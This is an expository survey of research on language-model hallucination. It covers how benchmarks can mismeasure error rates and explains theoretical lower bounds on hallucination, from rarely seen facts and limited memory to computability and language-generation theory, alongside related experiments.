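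The top five of 18 models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right. Given several tries, all five solved every family at least once, but on average they solved only 85.8% of families consistently. Across all 18 models, the gap between solving a family at least once and solving it every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's own Gemini 4 Neon (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*). With 136 families, the top score is uncertain by roughly 4 or 5 points either way.

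These figures don't measure how often models fail on easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had failed on it in four attempts, and they wanted failures that would look absurd. Most of the wrong answers (73%) were in visual perception, so the exam has limited relevance to invented facts in text. The gap between occasional and consistent success is more informative than either score, and it is large enough that a single-attempt rate should not be taken as a guarantee about any particular question.

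### Faulty, outdated and leaked questions

Label errors limit how low a measured error rate should go. If 3% of a test's reference answers are wrong and a model's true error rate is 2%, the test will report about 5%, and most of the reported errors will be mistakes in the test. Such mistakes mattered little when models failed on a third of the questions, but they matter a great deal now, as the corrected labels for the POPE image questions showed. A model whose measured error rate is well below the share of wrong reference answers is also suspicious, since it must be reproducing some of those answers and may have seen them in training.

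Reference answers also go out of date. SimpleQA avoids the problem by accepting only questions with permanent answers, but this leaves out most of what people ask about benefits, prices or officeholders. Full Fact includes such questions, so someone has to keep checking the answer key as well as the models.

If test questions leak into the training data, the reported rate is too low. A model that would get 20% of new questions wrong, but has memorized the answers to 30% of the test, will show a rate of 14%. Developers can also fit a test without seeing its answers, by trying many versions of a model and reporting the best. Norman and colleagues recall a team that submitted 200 models to an image-recognition contest in 2015, more than all the other entrants combined. If 200 models all had a true error rate of 5%, and their errors on a 1,000-question test were independent, the lowest measured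 rate would be about 3.1%.

Keeping questions private helps guard against memorization. Google DeepMind has published only about a fifth of Humanity's First Exam, and Artificial Analysis compares scores on public and private questions to look for memorization. But a tester normally has to send private questions to the developer's servers to get answers. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments for this kind of proprietary benchmark.

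Even well-made tests can rank models differently because they measure different things. GPT-6.2 Astra has the top score on Humanity's First Exam, but its hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience is far higher than Gemini 4 Carbon's. In MonperrusBench, Gemini 3 Pro made four errors and the older Gemini 2.0 Flash made none, but this difference could easily be chance because each model generated only one biography.

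### Should tests be open and written by experts?

Norman and colleagues argue that hallucination tests should be repeatable, open and specific to a field such as medicine. Developers could then run a test privately as often as they liked, instead of submitting repeatedly to a public leaderboard. Outsiders could inspect the questions, code and scores. Experts in the field would help from the start, because non-experts don't know which questions matter or what a good answer looks like.

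Their evidence is a case study of 64 questions about American voting procedures and medical diagnosis. They used 12 automatic measures to compare answers from a political consultant and a physician with those of GPT-3.5 Turbo, now long obsolete. The physician scored as more prone to hallucination than the model. He had cited no sources, and when the researchers pressed him for one, he said "med school". He had also made more factual claims and mentioned several possible diagnoses, as doctors do.

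This case illustrates an invalid measure well, but it is weaker evidence for involving experts early. The measures counted surface features such as claims and references, so they would probably have scored the physician wrongly no matter who wrote the questions. A judge that checked his claims against medical literature might have done better on the same test.

Expert answers are expensive, since specialists can charge hundreds of dollars an hour. Norman and colleagues respond that this is tiny compared with the cost of training a model, and that many teams can reuse the same answers for years. The cost comparison is convincing, but years of reuse is too optimistic for voting rules or drug guidance, which change. Norman and colleagues also expect companies to invest too little in shared tests, because competitors would benefit. As one counterexample, Google DeepMind released an exam on which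 a rival's model has the top score, though most of the questions remain private.

Openness is harder to defend, because published questions can end up in training data. Testers can partly address this by publishing the method, the code and a sample of the questions, keeping the rest private, and replacing questions regularly. Outsiders then have to trust the testers about the private questions, and replacing questions means paying the experts again, which keeps specialist tests small. Even if a model answered all 64 questions in the case study correctly, its error rate on such questions could still be almost 5%.

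## How much must a language model hallucinate about facts it has rarely or never seen?

Researchers have proved a lower bound on how often a base model hallucinates about facts that follow no pattern. If the model imitates its training text well, its rate of false statements about these facts must be at least close to the share of them that appear only once in the training data. The proofs allow a lower rate for a model that declines to answer whenever it is unsure, so they explain where hallucinations come from better than they predict a finished chatbot's error rate.

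### Facts with no pattern

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) distinguishes arbitrary facts from systematic ones. That 572 is less than 120,523 is a systematic fact, which a model that has learned how numbers work can tell even if no document states it. A stranger's birthday is arbitrary because knowing other people's birthdays doesn't help to work it out.

Another of their examples is a sentence saying that a named woman ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. On a phone keyboard, "sandwich" is a good suggestion after "tuna", since people do write such sentences. But if a model makes up such a sentence about a specific person, place and day, the sentence is almost certainly false. Pretraining optimizes the model for prediction, and people then use the same probabilities to generate statements.

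### Counting the facts seen once

The missing mass is the probability that the next fact drawn from the source of the training data does not appear in the training data. Alan Turing found a simple way to estimate it, even though it concerns facts that nobody has collected yet. His estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, is the share of the sample made up of items that occur exactly once.

Suppose a training set contains ten statements of birthdays. Four give Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and the other three each give a different local councillor's. Three of the ten statements occur only once, so the estimated missing mass is 30%. If we remove one of the ten at random, there is a 30% chance that the other nine don't contain it. The next statement from the source is about as likely to be one that the training set doesn't contain.

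If a fact has probability q, the chance that it occurs exactly once in n draws is n·q(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹, so it adds q(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹ to the expected share of draws that yield a fact seen only once. It adds q(1 − q)ⁿ to the expected missing mass. The second term is the first multiplied by 1 − q, and when each is summed over all facts, the totals differ by at most 1/n.

The estimate is very rough with ten statements, but with a million it is within about 0.6 percentage points of the truth 99% of the time, according to a guarantee that Kalai and colleagues use. Because the estimate weights facts by how often they come up, data with a missing mass of 30% may lack nearly all birthdays, not just 30% of them, if most people's birthdays hardly ever appear in print.

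### The Kalai–Vempala bound

Kalai and Vempala assume a source that produces documents at random, each with at most one statement. A statement is a fact if the source has any chance of producing it (the facts are the "support" of the document distribution). Every other plausible statement is a hallucination. The training data therefore contain no falsehoods, whereas real data contain errors, which would presumably raise the hallucination rate.

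They also assume that facts are sparse, meaning that plausible falsehoods far outnumber truths. The most important assumption, regularity, is that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and has the same expected probability under the source. The model then has no basis for telling unseen truths from unseen falsehoods.

Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − ε,

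g(H) ≥ M₁ − Mis − 3|F| / (ε|H|) − √(6 ln(6/ε) / n)

Here g(H) is the hallucination rate, the probability that a statement generated without a prompt is false. M₁ is the number of facts seen exactly once in training ("monofacts") divided by n, the number of training documents. |F|/|H| is the ratio of true to false statements, or an upper limit on it.

Mis is the model's miscalibration. To compute it, one groups the statements to which the model assigns similar probabilities and replaces the source's probability for each statement with the average for its group. Mis is half the sum of the absolute differences between these averages and the model's probabilities. It compares the model's probabilities with how often statements occur in text, whereas the expected calibration error described earlier compares confidence with accuracy. Here too, a model that spreads its probability evenly over all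 plausible statements is perfectly calibrated.

Suppose 30% of a million documents contain a fact seen once, and falsehoods outnumber facts a million to one. At 99% confidence, the last two terms of the bound are 0.03 and 0.6 percentage points, so a perfectly calibrated model hallucinates at least 29% of the time. With a miscalibration of 10 percentage points, the bound falls to 19%.

In the proof, the Good–Turing estimate implies that the source puts about M₁ of its probability on unseen statements, and a calibrated model has to put nearly as much there. Averaging within groups could shift some probability from unseen facts to seen ones in the same group, but there are so many unseen statements that the expected shift is negligible. Each unseen statement has the same tiny chance of being true, so almost all of the probability the model puts on them is expected to fall on falsehoods, whether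 the model concentrates it on a few statements or spreads it evenly.

In general, the lower bound on the hallucination rate cannot be raised much. Kalai and Vempala describe a program that outputs a random unseen statement with probability M₁ and otherwise repeats a random fact from its training data. This program is almost perfectly calibrated, and its hallucination rate is at most M₁.

The bound applies separately to each type of fact. Most published papers appear in many places, such as indexes and their authors' web pages, so few references should occur only once in the training data. Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical reason for models to invent references, and suggest limited model capacity as another cause. They also see no statistical reason for errors in summaries of a supplied document, because a program could check each summary against the document and discard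 those with errors. These are faithfulness errors, and the bound concerns only factuality errors made from memory.

The theorem works badly for birthdays, even though they seem an ideal case. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so at 99% confidence the sparsity term subtracts 300/364, or 82 percentage points, from the bound and leaves almost nothing. Birthdays also violate strict regularity, because once the data give someone's birthday, every other date for that person is false. The later paper by Kalai and colleagues solves both problems.

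### From generating statements to recognizing them

Kalai and colleagues reduce the problem to a simpler one, a quiz with the question "Is this output valid?" Half the items are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution p. The other half are errors, all equally likely. Any language model can take this quiz: it answers "valid" if it gives the text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They prove that

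err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the probability that the model generates an error, err_iiv is the share of quiz items it gets wrong, and |V| is the number of valid texts. The last term, δ, is a calibration gap. It compares the total probability of all texts above the threshold under the model with their total probability under p.

For a single unknown birthday, the bound is almost equal to the true error rate. A model with no information gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, which is below the threshold of 1/364, so it labels every date an error. It gets half the quiz wrong, and δ is zero. The bound is therefore 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the true error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

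The proof treats the two kinds of quiz mistake separately. If the model wrongly accepts an error, that error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the quiz, but the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. Any valid texts the model wrongly rejects must lie below the threshold. By calibration, the model generates texts below the threshold as often as p does, to within δ. At most |V| of these texts are valid, each with probability at most 1/|E|, so valid texts account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's total probability. The rest of what the model generates below the threshold must be errors.

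Pretraining tends to make δ small for much the same reason that it calibrates a base model's confidence in its answers. If we multiply the probabilities of all texts above the threshold by a number slightly different from one, then rescale all probabilities so they still add up to one, the slope of the training loss under this change equals δ in size. Training should therefore already have brought δ close to zero. This argument needs calibration at only one threshold, a weaker condition than a low expected calibration error.

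The reduction also covers errors unrelated to rare facts. A trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two, can't tell whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind" when the only clue is a "she" or "he" earlier in the sentence. If both are equally common, it gets at least half of such sentences wrong, however much data it has. The chatbot DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and got it right. Kalai and colleagues attribute such mistakes to a poor model, so a better model can fix them.

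### Prompts and "I don't know"

The 2025 paper also adds prompts and abstentions, which the earlier theorem left out. In its model of arbitrary facts, each prompt has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, and the training data sometimes give "I don't know" instead. That reply counts as valid. The singleton rate sr is the number of prompts that appear exactly once with a real answer, divided by the number N of training examples. With 99% probability,

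err ≥ sr − 2/|E|_min − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E|_min is the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt. For birthdays, the second term is only 2/364, or about half a point. If the singleton rate is 20%, the bound for a calibrated model is about 19% with a billion training examples. With a million, it is under 8%, because the third term alone takes off nearly 12 points. The paper's own summary, that one should expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts, therefore applies only to very large data sets.

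The hallucination rate also depends on which questions people ask. It is an average weighted by how often each prompt occurs in training, so a question about Einstein's birthday counts far more than one about a councillor's. The same model could have a far higher rate on a test made up mainly of questions about obscure people.

A calibrated model can hallucinate often even though "I don't know" is always a valid answer, because it abstains only about as often as the writers of its training text did. If people who write about birthdays nearly always give a date, the model will too, even for people it has no information about. A model that always abstained would make no errors, but its δ would equal the share of training examples with real answers, and the bound would fall to zero or below.

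### Innovation

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, look for the simplest property that forces a model to hallucinate in the Kalai–Vempala framework. They identify innovation, written g(U), as the probability that the model gives to statements outside its training data. Unlike the missing mass, innovation depends only on the model and its training data, and a developer can estimate it by generating statements and counting how many are new.

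One direction is immediate. All the training data are true in this framework, so any hallucination must be an unseen statement, and a model that hallucinates must innovate. The converse holds with high probability. If there are at most K facts and |U| unseen statements, and each unseen statement is equally likely to be true, that chance is at most K/|U|. A model that gives any probability to an unseen statement therefore hallucinates with probability at least 1 − K/|U|. They also bound the rate. With probability at least 1 − ε,

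g(H) ≥ g(U) · (1 − K / (ε|U|))

With a million facts and a trillion unseen statements, at least 99.99% of the new statements a model produces are false, at 99% confidence. This is close to assuming the conclusion, because the regularity assumption already rules out guessing well. The result is still useful because it applies whether or not the model is calibrated. A badly calibrated model can avoid these errors only if it also stops producing new statements.

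More data alone can't eliminate hallucination while the model still innovates, because the size of the data set doesn't appear in Das and Srivastava's bound. Their bound assumes only that unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Kalai and Vempala's theorem also assumes that these statements have the same expected probability. Without that second assumption, its error term grows with the number of documents. In the example with a million facts, this would make the bound uninformative after about 10,000 documents, so the theorem couldn't rule out that enough data would remove hallucination.

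The condition at the end matters because more data can reduce innovation. If new documents fill most of the gaps, the missing mass falls, and a model can stay calibrated while producing fewer unseen statements. This may happen slowly. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many collections with a long tail of rare items, the share of items seen only once stays about the same as the collection grows.

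Das and Srivastava also restate their result in terms of missing mass, but this version divides the missing mass by K + 1. With a million facts and a missing mass of 30%, the guaranteed minimum hallucination rate is at most 0.00003%. This bound shows that hallucination doesn't vanish, but it is too small to be useful for predicting a rate.

### Are all unseen statements equally likely?

The assumption of regularity is reasonable for birthdays but not for science, because a chemist who has seen many compounds can make better guesses about new ones than someone who combines elements at random. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) show that the original assumptions leave almost no room for a model to state a new truth. They note that during their work, frontier models contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian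 conjecture, a famous problem in algebra.

They therefore split the unseen statements in two. Most are still hopeless guesses, but a "frontier" contains candidates whose chance of being true lies between α and β. For the statements that a model generates there, the expected ratio of discoveries to hallucinations satisfies

α/(1 − α) ≤ discoveries / hallucinations ≤ β/(1 − β)

If each candidate fact has a 50% chance of being true, the model makes one hallucination per discovery. If the chances are between 10% and 20%, it makes four to nine hallucinations per discovery. Facts seen once are then helpful as well as harmful, because they indicate how much remains to be found.

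Uzunoglu and colleagues concede that α and β are hard to estimate, so the formula doesn't yet predict rates for real models. It also describes a model's output before any checking, and a mathematician or a proof-checking program can then discard the failures. Das and Srivastava similarly suggest that feedback on outputs may reduce hallucination while a model keeps innovating.

### How a model can escape the bounds

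None of these theorems shows that every language model must hallucinate. A program that only repeats its training data never states a falsehood in this framework, and neither does one that always says "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues describe a slightly more useful program that answers questions using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and abstains on everything else. The bounds apply only to good models of text, which these programs are not. Kalai and colleagues write in OpenAI's summary of their paper that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain.

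Current chatbots avoid some errors by declining to answer. Gemini 4 Argon, for example, declines nearly all the AA-Omniscience questions that it can't answer correctly. A base model that imitated ordinary text would presumably guess far more often.

The bounds rely on calibration, and post-training often reduces the calibration that Nakkiran and colleagues found in base models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six base models with their tuned versions and reports that tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average but expected calibration error by 13.1%. Putting the question in the usual chat format raised calibration error further.

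Poor calibration only weakens the lower bound; it doesn't make a model more truthful. The miscalibration in that study was overconfidence, which probably leads to more false answers. To benefit from miscalibration, a model has to abstain or keep to well-known facts more than its training text does. Tests that reward guessing discourage developers from training models to do this.

Retrieval helps by supplying facts that the model has seen too rarely to learn. Kalai and Vempala think that looking facts up in a database is worthwhile even if it contains only the training data, since a model may not have retained everything it saw. Das and Srivastava treat a model and its search tool as one system with a larger set of observed statements. The combined system can still produce statements outside that set, for instance when no page gives the councillor's birthday and the model states one anyway.

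### Tests with controlled training data

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, ran the first experiments on the predicted relationship. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the previous one. They trained each model on 10,000 film records and varied how often records repeated. Each record listed an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. A bigram model hallucinates when it joins the start of one record to the end of another.

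As the share of records seen once (the monofact rate) rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The theorem predicts this direction, but someone who knew only the monofact rate would have expected about twice as many hallucinations. The gap doesn't contradict the theorem, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied with the model and the data, so they used the bound as a guide to the direction of the effect and did not check it strictly.

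They then fine-tuned four small, old language models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies. To test the role of calibration, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training, which made the models overconfident about those people. In the smallest T5 model, with a monofact rate of about 28%, hallucinations in freely generated biographies fell by roughly 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, whereas ordinary training would have kept improving it.

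The same treatment increased hallucinations in the GPT-2 models, which share their basic design with most current chatbots. Repeating examples at the start of training reduced hallucinations by 8% to 10%. So miscalibration can lower the hallucination rate, as the theory allows, but its effect depends on where the model becomes overconfident. A model that assigns too much probability to a few biographies will also mention those people too often.

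Das and Srivastava repeated a version of this experiment with invented biographies. In their simple word-sequence models, every new record was false, so the innovation rate equaled the hallucination rate. They then trained similar models on 2,350 customer reviews and asked people and four language models whether each generated text could be a review. The share of rejected texts closely tracked the share of new ones. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the judges checked only whether a text made sense as a review, so a fluent but false one would have passed.

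Uzunoglu and colleagues used much more recent models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b. In one task, a model had to name a material from its properties and the elements it might contain. The researchers varied the share of training examples whose combination of elements appeared only once. The larger this share, the more held-out materials both models identified. For gpt-oss-20b, the researchers also checked materials from the same period as the training data, and found that hallucinations rose along with discoveries. Discoveries still increased when the number of different combinations was fixed, so greater variety in the data doesn't explain the effect.

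The test matches the theory only loosely. The theorems concern single facts seen once, but the test uses combinations of elements seen once, and one combination can cover several materials (water and hydrogen peroxide both consist of hydrogen and oxygen). The scoring also accepted only the recorded formula, so some answers scored as hallucinations may have been real materials that fit the description.

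### Evidence from large models

Developers seldom release their training data, so researchers usually have to estimate indirectly how often a model has seen a fact. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) counted how often short word sequences from each prompt occurred in a model's pretraining text. When the answer wasn't in a supplied passage, prompts with more frequent sequences led to fewer hallucinations on average. This fits the theory, but a prompt can use common wording to ask about a fact that rarely appears in the training data.

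*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) found almost no relationship between how common a medical concept was and how often models hallucinated its code. The models, which included GPT-5.2, had to match medical terms to numerical codes in SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary. The correlation was −0.039, so frequency accounted for only about 0.15% of the variation.

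This result counts against a simple rule that rare concepts produce more errors, but it does not test the theorems. The models had been through post-training, and the frequencies came from 100,000 hospital discharge summaries. Software had to assign the codes to those summaries, so a concept common in hospital notes could have a code that rarely appears in a model's training text. None of these studies counts how often individual facts appear in a large base model's training data and compares the predicted minimum error rate with the model's actual error rate on those facts.

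## What limits come from finite memory, computability and continuous generation?

The bounds on rare facts depend on what the training data lack. A model can also make errors about facts it saw in training, because it cannot store them all. Other proofs derive errors from the theory of computation, from the requirement that a model be able to produce every valid output, or from the smoothness of the generators behind many image and robot models. Not all of these proofs quantify the error, and some have little bearing on the systems people use.

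### Storing a set in too little memory

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, treat the recall of random facts as membership testing, in which the model decides whether a plausible statement belongs to the set of known facts. They assume a closed world, where every statement outside the set is false. The missing mass is therefore not a factor, and a model with enough memory would make no errors.

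The Bloom filter, a tool for this task, dates from 1970. Suppose a browser has to check web addresses against a list of dangerous ones that takes too much space to store in full. A Bloom filter stores only a row of bits, all initially 0. For each dangerous address, several hash functions (fixed formulas that turn text into seemingly random numbers) pick positions in the row, and the program sets those bits to 1. To check an address, the program computes its positions in the same way and looks at the bits there. If any of them is 0, the address is certainly not on the list. If all of them are 1, the filter reports a match, although other addresses may have set those bits. The filter never misses a dangerous address, but it sometimes flags a harmless one, and it does so more often when it has fewer bits.

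Guo and Li's model gives each statement a confidence score between 0 and 1 instead of a plain yes or no. How much memory it needs depends on how different the scores on facts are from the scores on non-facts. The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_x P(x) · log₂(P(x) / Q(x))

Here P(x) is the share of facts that get score x, and Q(x) is the share of non-facts that get it. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same, and it is large if the scores typical of facts are rare among non-facts. Guo and Li prove that when facts are a tiny share of all plausible statements,

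bits needed per fact = the smallest possible KL(P ‖ Q)

where the minimum covers all pairs of distributions that keep the average errors on facts and on non-facts within chosen limits. No method can do with less memory, and some method comes as close to this figure as one likes.

For a filter that accepts every fact and a share ε of the non-facts, the sum has only one term, and the filter needs log₂(1/ε) bits per fact. With ten bits per fact, ε is 1/1,024. One way to build such a filter is to choose from a numbered list of random rules, each of which accepts 1 in 1,024 of all statements. The chance that a given rule accepts all n facts is 1/1,024ⁿ, so one has to search about 1,024ⁿ rules to find one that does. Writing down that rule's number takes 10n bits, or 10 per fact. The chosen rule accepts every fact and 1 in 1,024 of the non-facts.

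An acceptance rate of 1 in 1,000 sounds low, but falsehoods can vastly outnumber facts. The last column assumes a million plausible non-facts for each fact:

| Bits per fact | Non-facts accepted | Falsehoods accepted per truth |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 31,250 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 977 |
| 15 | 1 in 32,768 | 31 |

An exact list of the facts would take about 21.4 bits per fact in this case. With roughly half that memory, a tester that accepts every fact also accepts nearly a thousand falsehoods for each fact. Guo and Li also conclude that no finite memory removes all false acceptances unless the model rejects everything, but this holds only in the limit of infinitely many plausible falsehoods.

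### Why a threshold doesn't help

Guo and Li show that when a model has too little memory and training minimizes log-loss, the unique optimum gives every fact the same score x*, gives a share q of the non-facts that same score, and gives all other non-facts zero. The log-loss is −ln x for a fact with score x and −ln(1 − x) for a non-fact. The share q is 2^(−b), where b is the number of bits of memory per fact. A user therefore cannot remove the high-scoring non-facts by discarding everything below a threshold such as 80%, unless the threshold also removes every fact.

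The formula for the divergence partly explains this, because it sums terms only over scores that facts receive. Suppose some non-facts score 0.4 and no fact does. Lowering the score of those non-facts to zero reduces the loss without changing the divergence, and so without changing the memory required. At the optimum, each non-fact therefore scores either zero or the same as some fact. The full proof shows that all facts share one score, x*, so no threshold can remove the non-facts at x* without also removing every fact.

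How confident the model sounds depends on how training weights the two groups. If the average loss on facts has weight w relative to the average loss on non-facts, setting the slope of the total loss to zero gives

x* = w / (w + q)

With equal weights and 10 bits per fact, the shared score is 99.9%. If every plausible statement counted equally, with a million non-facts per fact, w would be one millionth and the score about 0.1%, which is the true share of facts among the accepted statements. A threshold on the score fails in both cases, but the errors get a high score only in the first. The theorem is therefore a better explanation of why some false statements look like true ones than of why they sound confident.

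The result also depends on log-loss, which very heavily penalizes a near-zero score for a true fact. If a filter may reject half the facts, the same 10 bits per fact reduce the share of non-facts it accepts from 1 in 1,024 to about 1 in 4 million, because the memory saved on the rejected facts can go to the others. With a million non-facts per fact, it would accept fewer than one falsehood for every two truths. A developer can't get this improvement by putting a threshold on a model already optimal for log-loss, since its scores no longer distinguish the facts it stored well. The model would have to learn during training which facts to reject. Guo and Li describe this as a trade-off between hallucination and over-refusal. A score that penalizes wrong answers more than abstentions, as Kalai and colleagues propose, would favor over-refusal.

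### Random strings and book numbers

To test the theorem, Guo and Li trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to distinguish 15,145 random strings of 15 letters (the "facts") from all other such strings (the "non-facts"). Storing the facts exactly would take about 58 bits per string. The networks had between 8,767 and 33,085 parameters and stored roughly 2 bits per parameter, so the middle-sized one, with 15,145 parameters, could store about 2 bits per string. With 2 bits per string, any scheme that accepts every fact must also accept at least a quarter of the non-facts.

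As predicted, some non-facts got the same high scores as the facts. The measured divergence between the two sets of scores was about 12% above the minimum for the networks' errors, so the networks used their memory almost as well as possible. Giving facts more weight in training made the networks recognize them more reliably but also sharply increased false acceptances. With little weight on facts, both sets of scores spread out, unlike the single shared score in the theory.

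Guo and Li then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model, on 10,000 facts at a time. The facts were random 13-digit numbers in four runs and real ISBNs, or book identification numbers, in eight. The false ISBNs had realistic prefixes and correct check digits. Training changed only a small add-on of 104,448 or 208,896 parameters. In all twelve runs the divergence was 14% to 22% above the minimum. Pretraining made the fine-tuning faster but had no measurable effect on the trade-off between memory and error. One ISBN run stored about 3.4 bits per fact, and with that much memory the best scheme that accepts every fact still accepts about 9% of the non-facts.

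The theory assumes that facts are rare among plausible statements, and the fit got worse when they weren't. When facts made up 30% of all possible strings, the small networks were 40% to 45% above the minimum.

These experiments support the theorem for networks that classify statements and have very little memory per fact. A chatbot has billions of parameters, so it may not be short of memory. Guo and Li argue that grammar, reasoning and other regularities take up much of the capacity first, because learning them reduces the training loss more than learning individual facts does, and that regularization (measures that stop a network from memorizing its data) reduces what is left. They cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues on invented personal profiles, in which a model with about 253 million parameters reached only about 40% accuracy on people who appeared four times in training. This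 makes a shortage plausible, but nobody has measured how many bits a large chatbot devotes to birthdays or legal cases, so the theorem doesn't yet predict its error rate. The theorem does support Kalai and Vempala's view that looking up facts helps even when they were in the training data.

### The diagonal argument

Headlines that hallucination is inevitable often come from a proof in computability theory, the study of what any program can compute. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) define a formal world in which every input has exactly one correct output. A model counts as hallucinating if, however long it trains, it still gets at least one input wrong. The proof adapts Georg Cantor's diagonal argument, which showed that some infinite sets are larger than others.

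Write down a list of models and a list of questions, and record every answer. Here the answers are single digits:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Model 3 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| "Truth" | 5 | 8 | 4 |

The last row adds one to each number on the diagonal (4, 7 and 3), so model 1 is wrong on question 1, model 2 on question 2, and so on down an infinite list. If the "true" answer to each question n instead differs from the answers of models 1 through n, then each model k is wrong on every question from question k on, which is infinitely many. The list can include every stage of every model's training and every program that runs within a practical time limit, which covers all existing language models.

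The argument's weakness is that it defines the "truth" to contradict the models on the list. Real facts, such as the capital of France, are not chosen that way. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), which restates the proof, acknowledges that it needs a ground truth defined outside the list. The proof shows that no model on the list is right in every conceivable world, which is much weaker than showing that every model must be wrong about the actual world.

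Xu and colleagues exempt models that never answer, and their theorem about individual models doesn't apply to one that receives outside information about the truth, for instance from a database. Their list of tasks that need more computation than a model performs is more useful in practice. For example, no chatbot could list every 40-letter string of A's and B's in a reply, because there are over a trillion. But a chatbot that admitted this would not be stating anything false.

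Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the mathematics but dispute its importance. They even strengthen the negative result by constructing a single set of correct answers on which every computable model errs on infinitely many inputs. But infinitely many inputs can have a tiny total probability. Suppose users ask question 1 half of the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that fails on every question from the 21st on would get infinitely many questions wrong, but on average users would see a wrong answer less than once in a million questions.

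They then prove that, for any set of correct answers and any distribution of questions, enough training data can make the probability of hallucination as small as one likes. The training questions must come from the same distribution as the users' questions, and the training answers must be acceptable. The proof uses a program that memorizes every question and answer in its training data and returns an empty reply to anything else. Once that data covers nearly all the questions people are likely to ask, the program rarely fails.

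The guarantee requires an impractical amount of data. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible inputs of up to 20 characters, and the guarantee needs even more examples than that. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge this and show that the requirement is nearly unavoidable without assumptions about language. They aimed only to rebut the diagonal argument, and they seem to succeed. The diagonal argument sets no lower bound on the probability of error, so if a real model hallucinates often, the cause must lie in its data, its algorithm or its limited computation. But their theorem is no reason to expect low hallucination rates, because nobody can collect that much data.

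### Covering a language without invalid output

A model could avoid errors by saying very little, but people want it to produce a wide range of valid text. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, study the simplest form of this problem. A "language" is any infinite set of strings, such as all grammatical sentences or all true statements. An opponent picks one language from a known list of candidates and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. After each string, the learner has to output a new one. It gets no feedback on its outputs, and it succeeds if, from some point on, every output belongs to the language.

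A simplified version of one of their examples uses whole numbers instead of sentences. The candidate languages are "all numbers from 0 up", "all numbers from −1 up", "all numbers from −2 up" and so on without end, plus "all whole numbers, positive and negative". The learner can always succeed by naming a positive number larger than any it has seen, because that number belongs to every candidate.

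Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that some strategy succeeds for every list of candidates that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, even an infinite one. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) summarizes their method. The learner keeps a chain of candidates, each of which contains every example seen so far and is a subset of the one before. It outputs a new string from the last candidate in the chain among those it has considered so far. After enough examples, the true language is in the chain and every later candidate is a subset of it, so the output belongs to the true language. The result was surprising because Mark Gold had shown in 1967 that learners often can't identify the true language, even for simple families of languages.

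Early on, the learner may pick a candidate that is too large and produce invalid strings, a rough analogue of hallucination. Later it loses breadth, because it moves to smaller and smaller subsets and may never produce most of the language. Engineers call a similar fault in generative models mode collapse. In the example, the learner that names ever larger positive numbers never outputs a new negative one.

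The same example shows why a learner can't always have both validity and breadth. Suppose that, after enough examples, the set of numbers a learner might output always matches the unseen part of the language exactly. The opponent reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner's possible outputs include no negative numbers. This must happen, since the language could be "all numbers from 0 up". The opponent then reveals −1 and continues with positive numbers until the possible outputs include nothing below −1, then reveals −2, and so on forever. Every whole number is eventually revealed, so the language is "all whole numbers". But the learner's possible outputs left out infinitely many valid negative numbers infinitely often, which contradicts the assumption.

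Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, prove this in general, including when examples arrive at random rather than from an opponent. They call a generator consistent if, as the training data grow, the chance that it can output anything invalid or already seen goes to zero. It has breadth if the chance that it can output every unseen valid string goes to one. If learners can't identify the language, no generator that builds its output token by token has both properties. A program can check whether such a generator could output a given string by following the string one token at a time. If the generator had both properties, the program could use these checks to identify the language, which is impossible by assumption.

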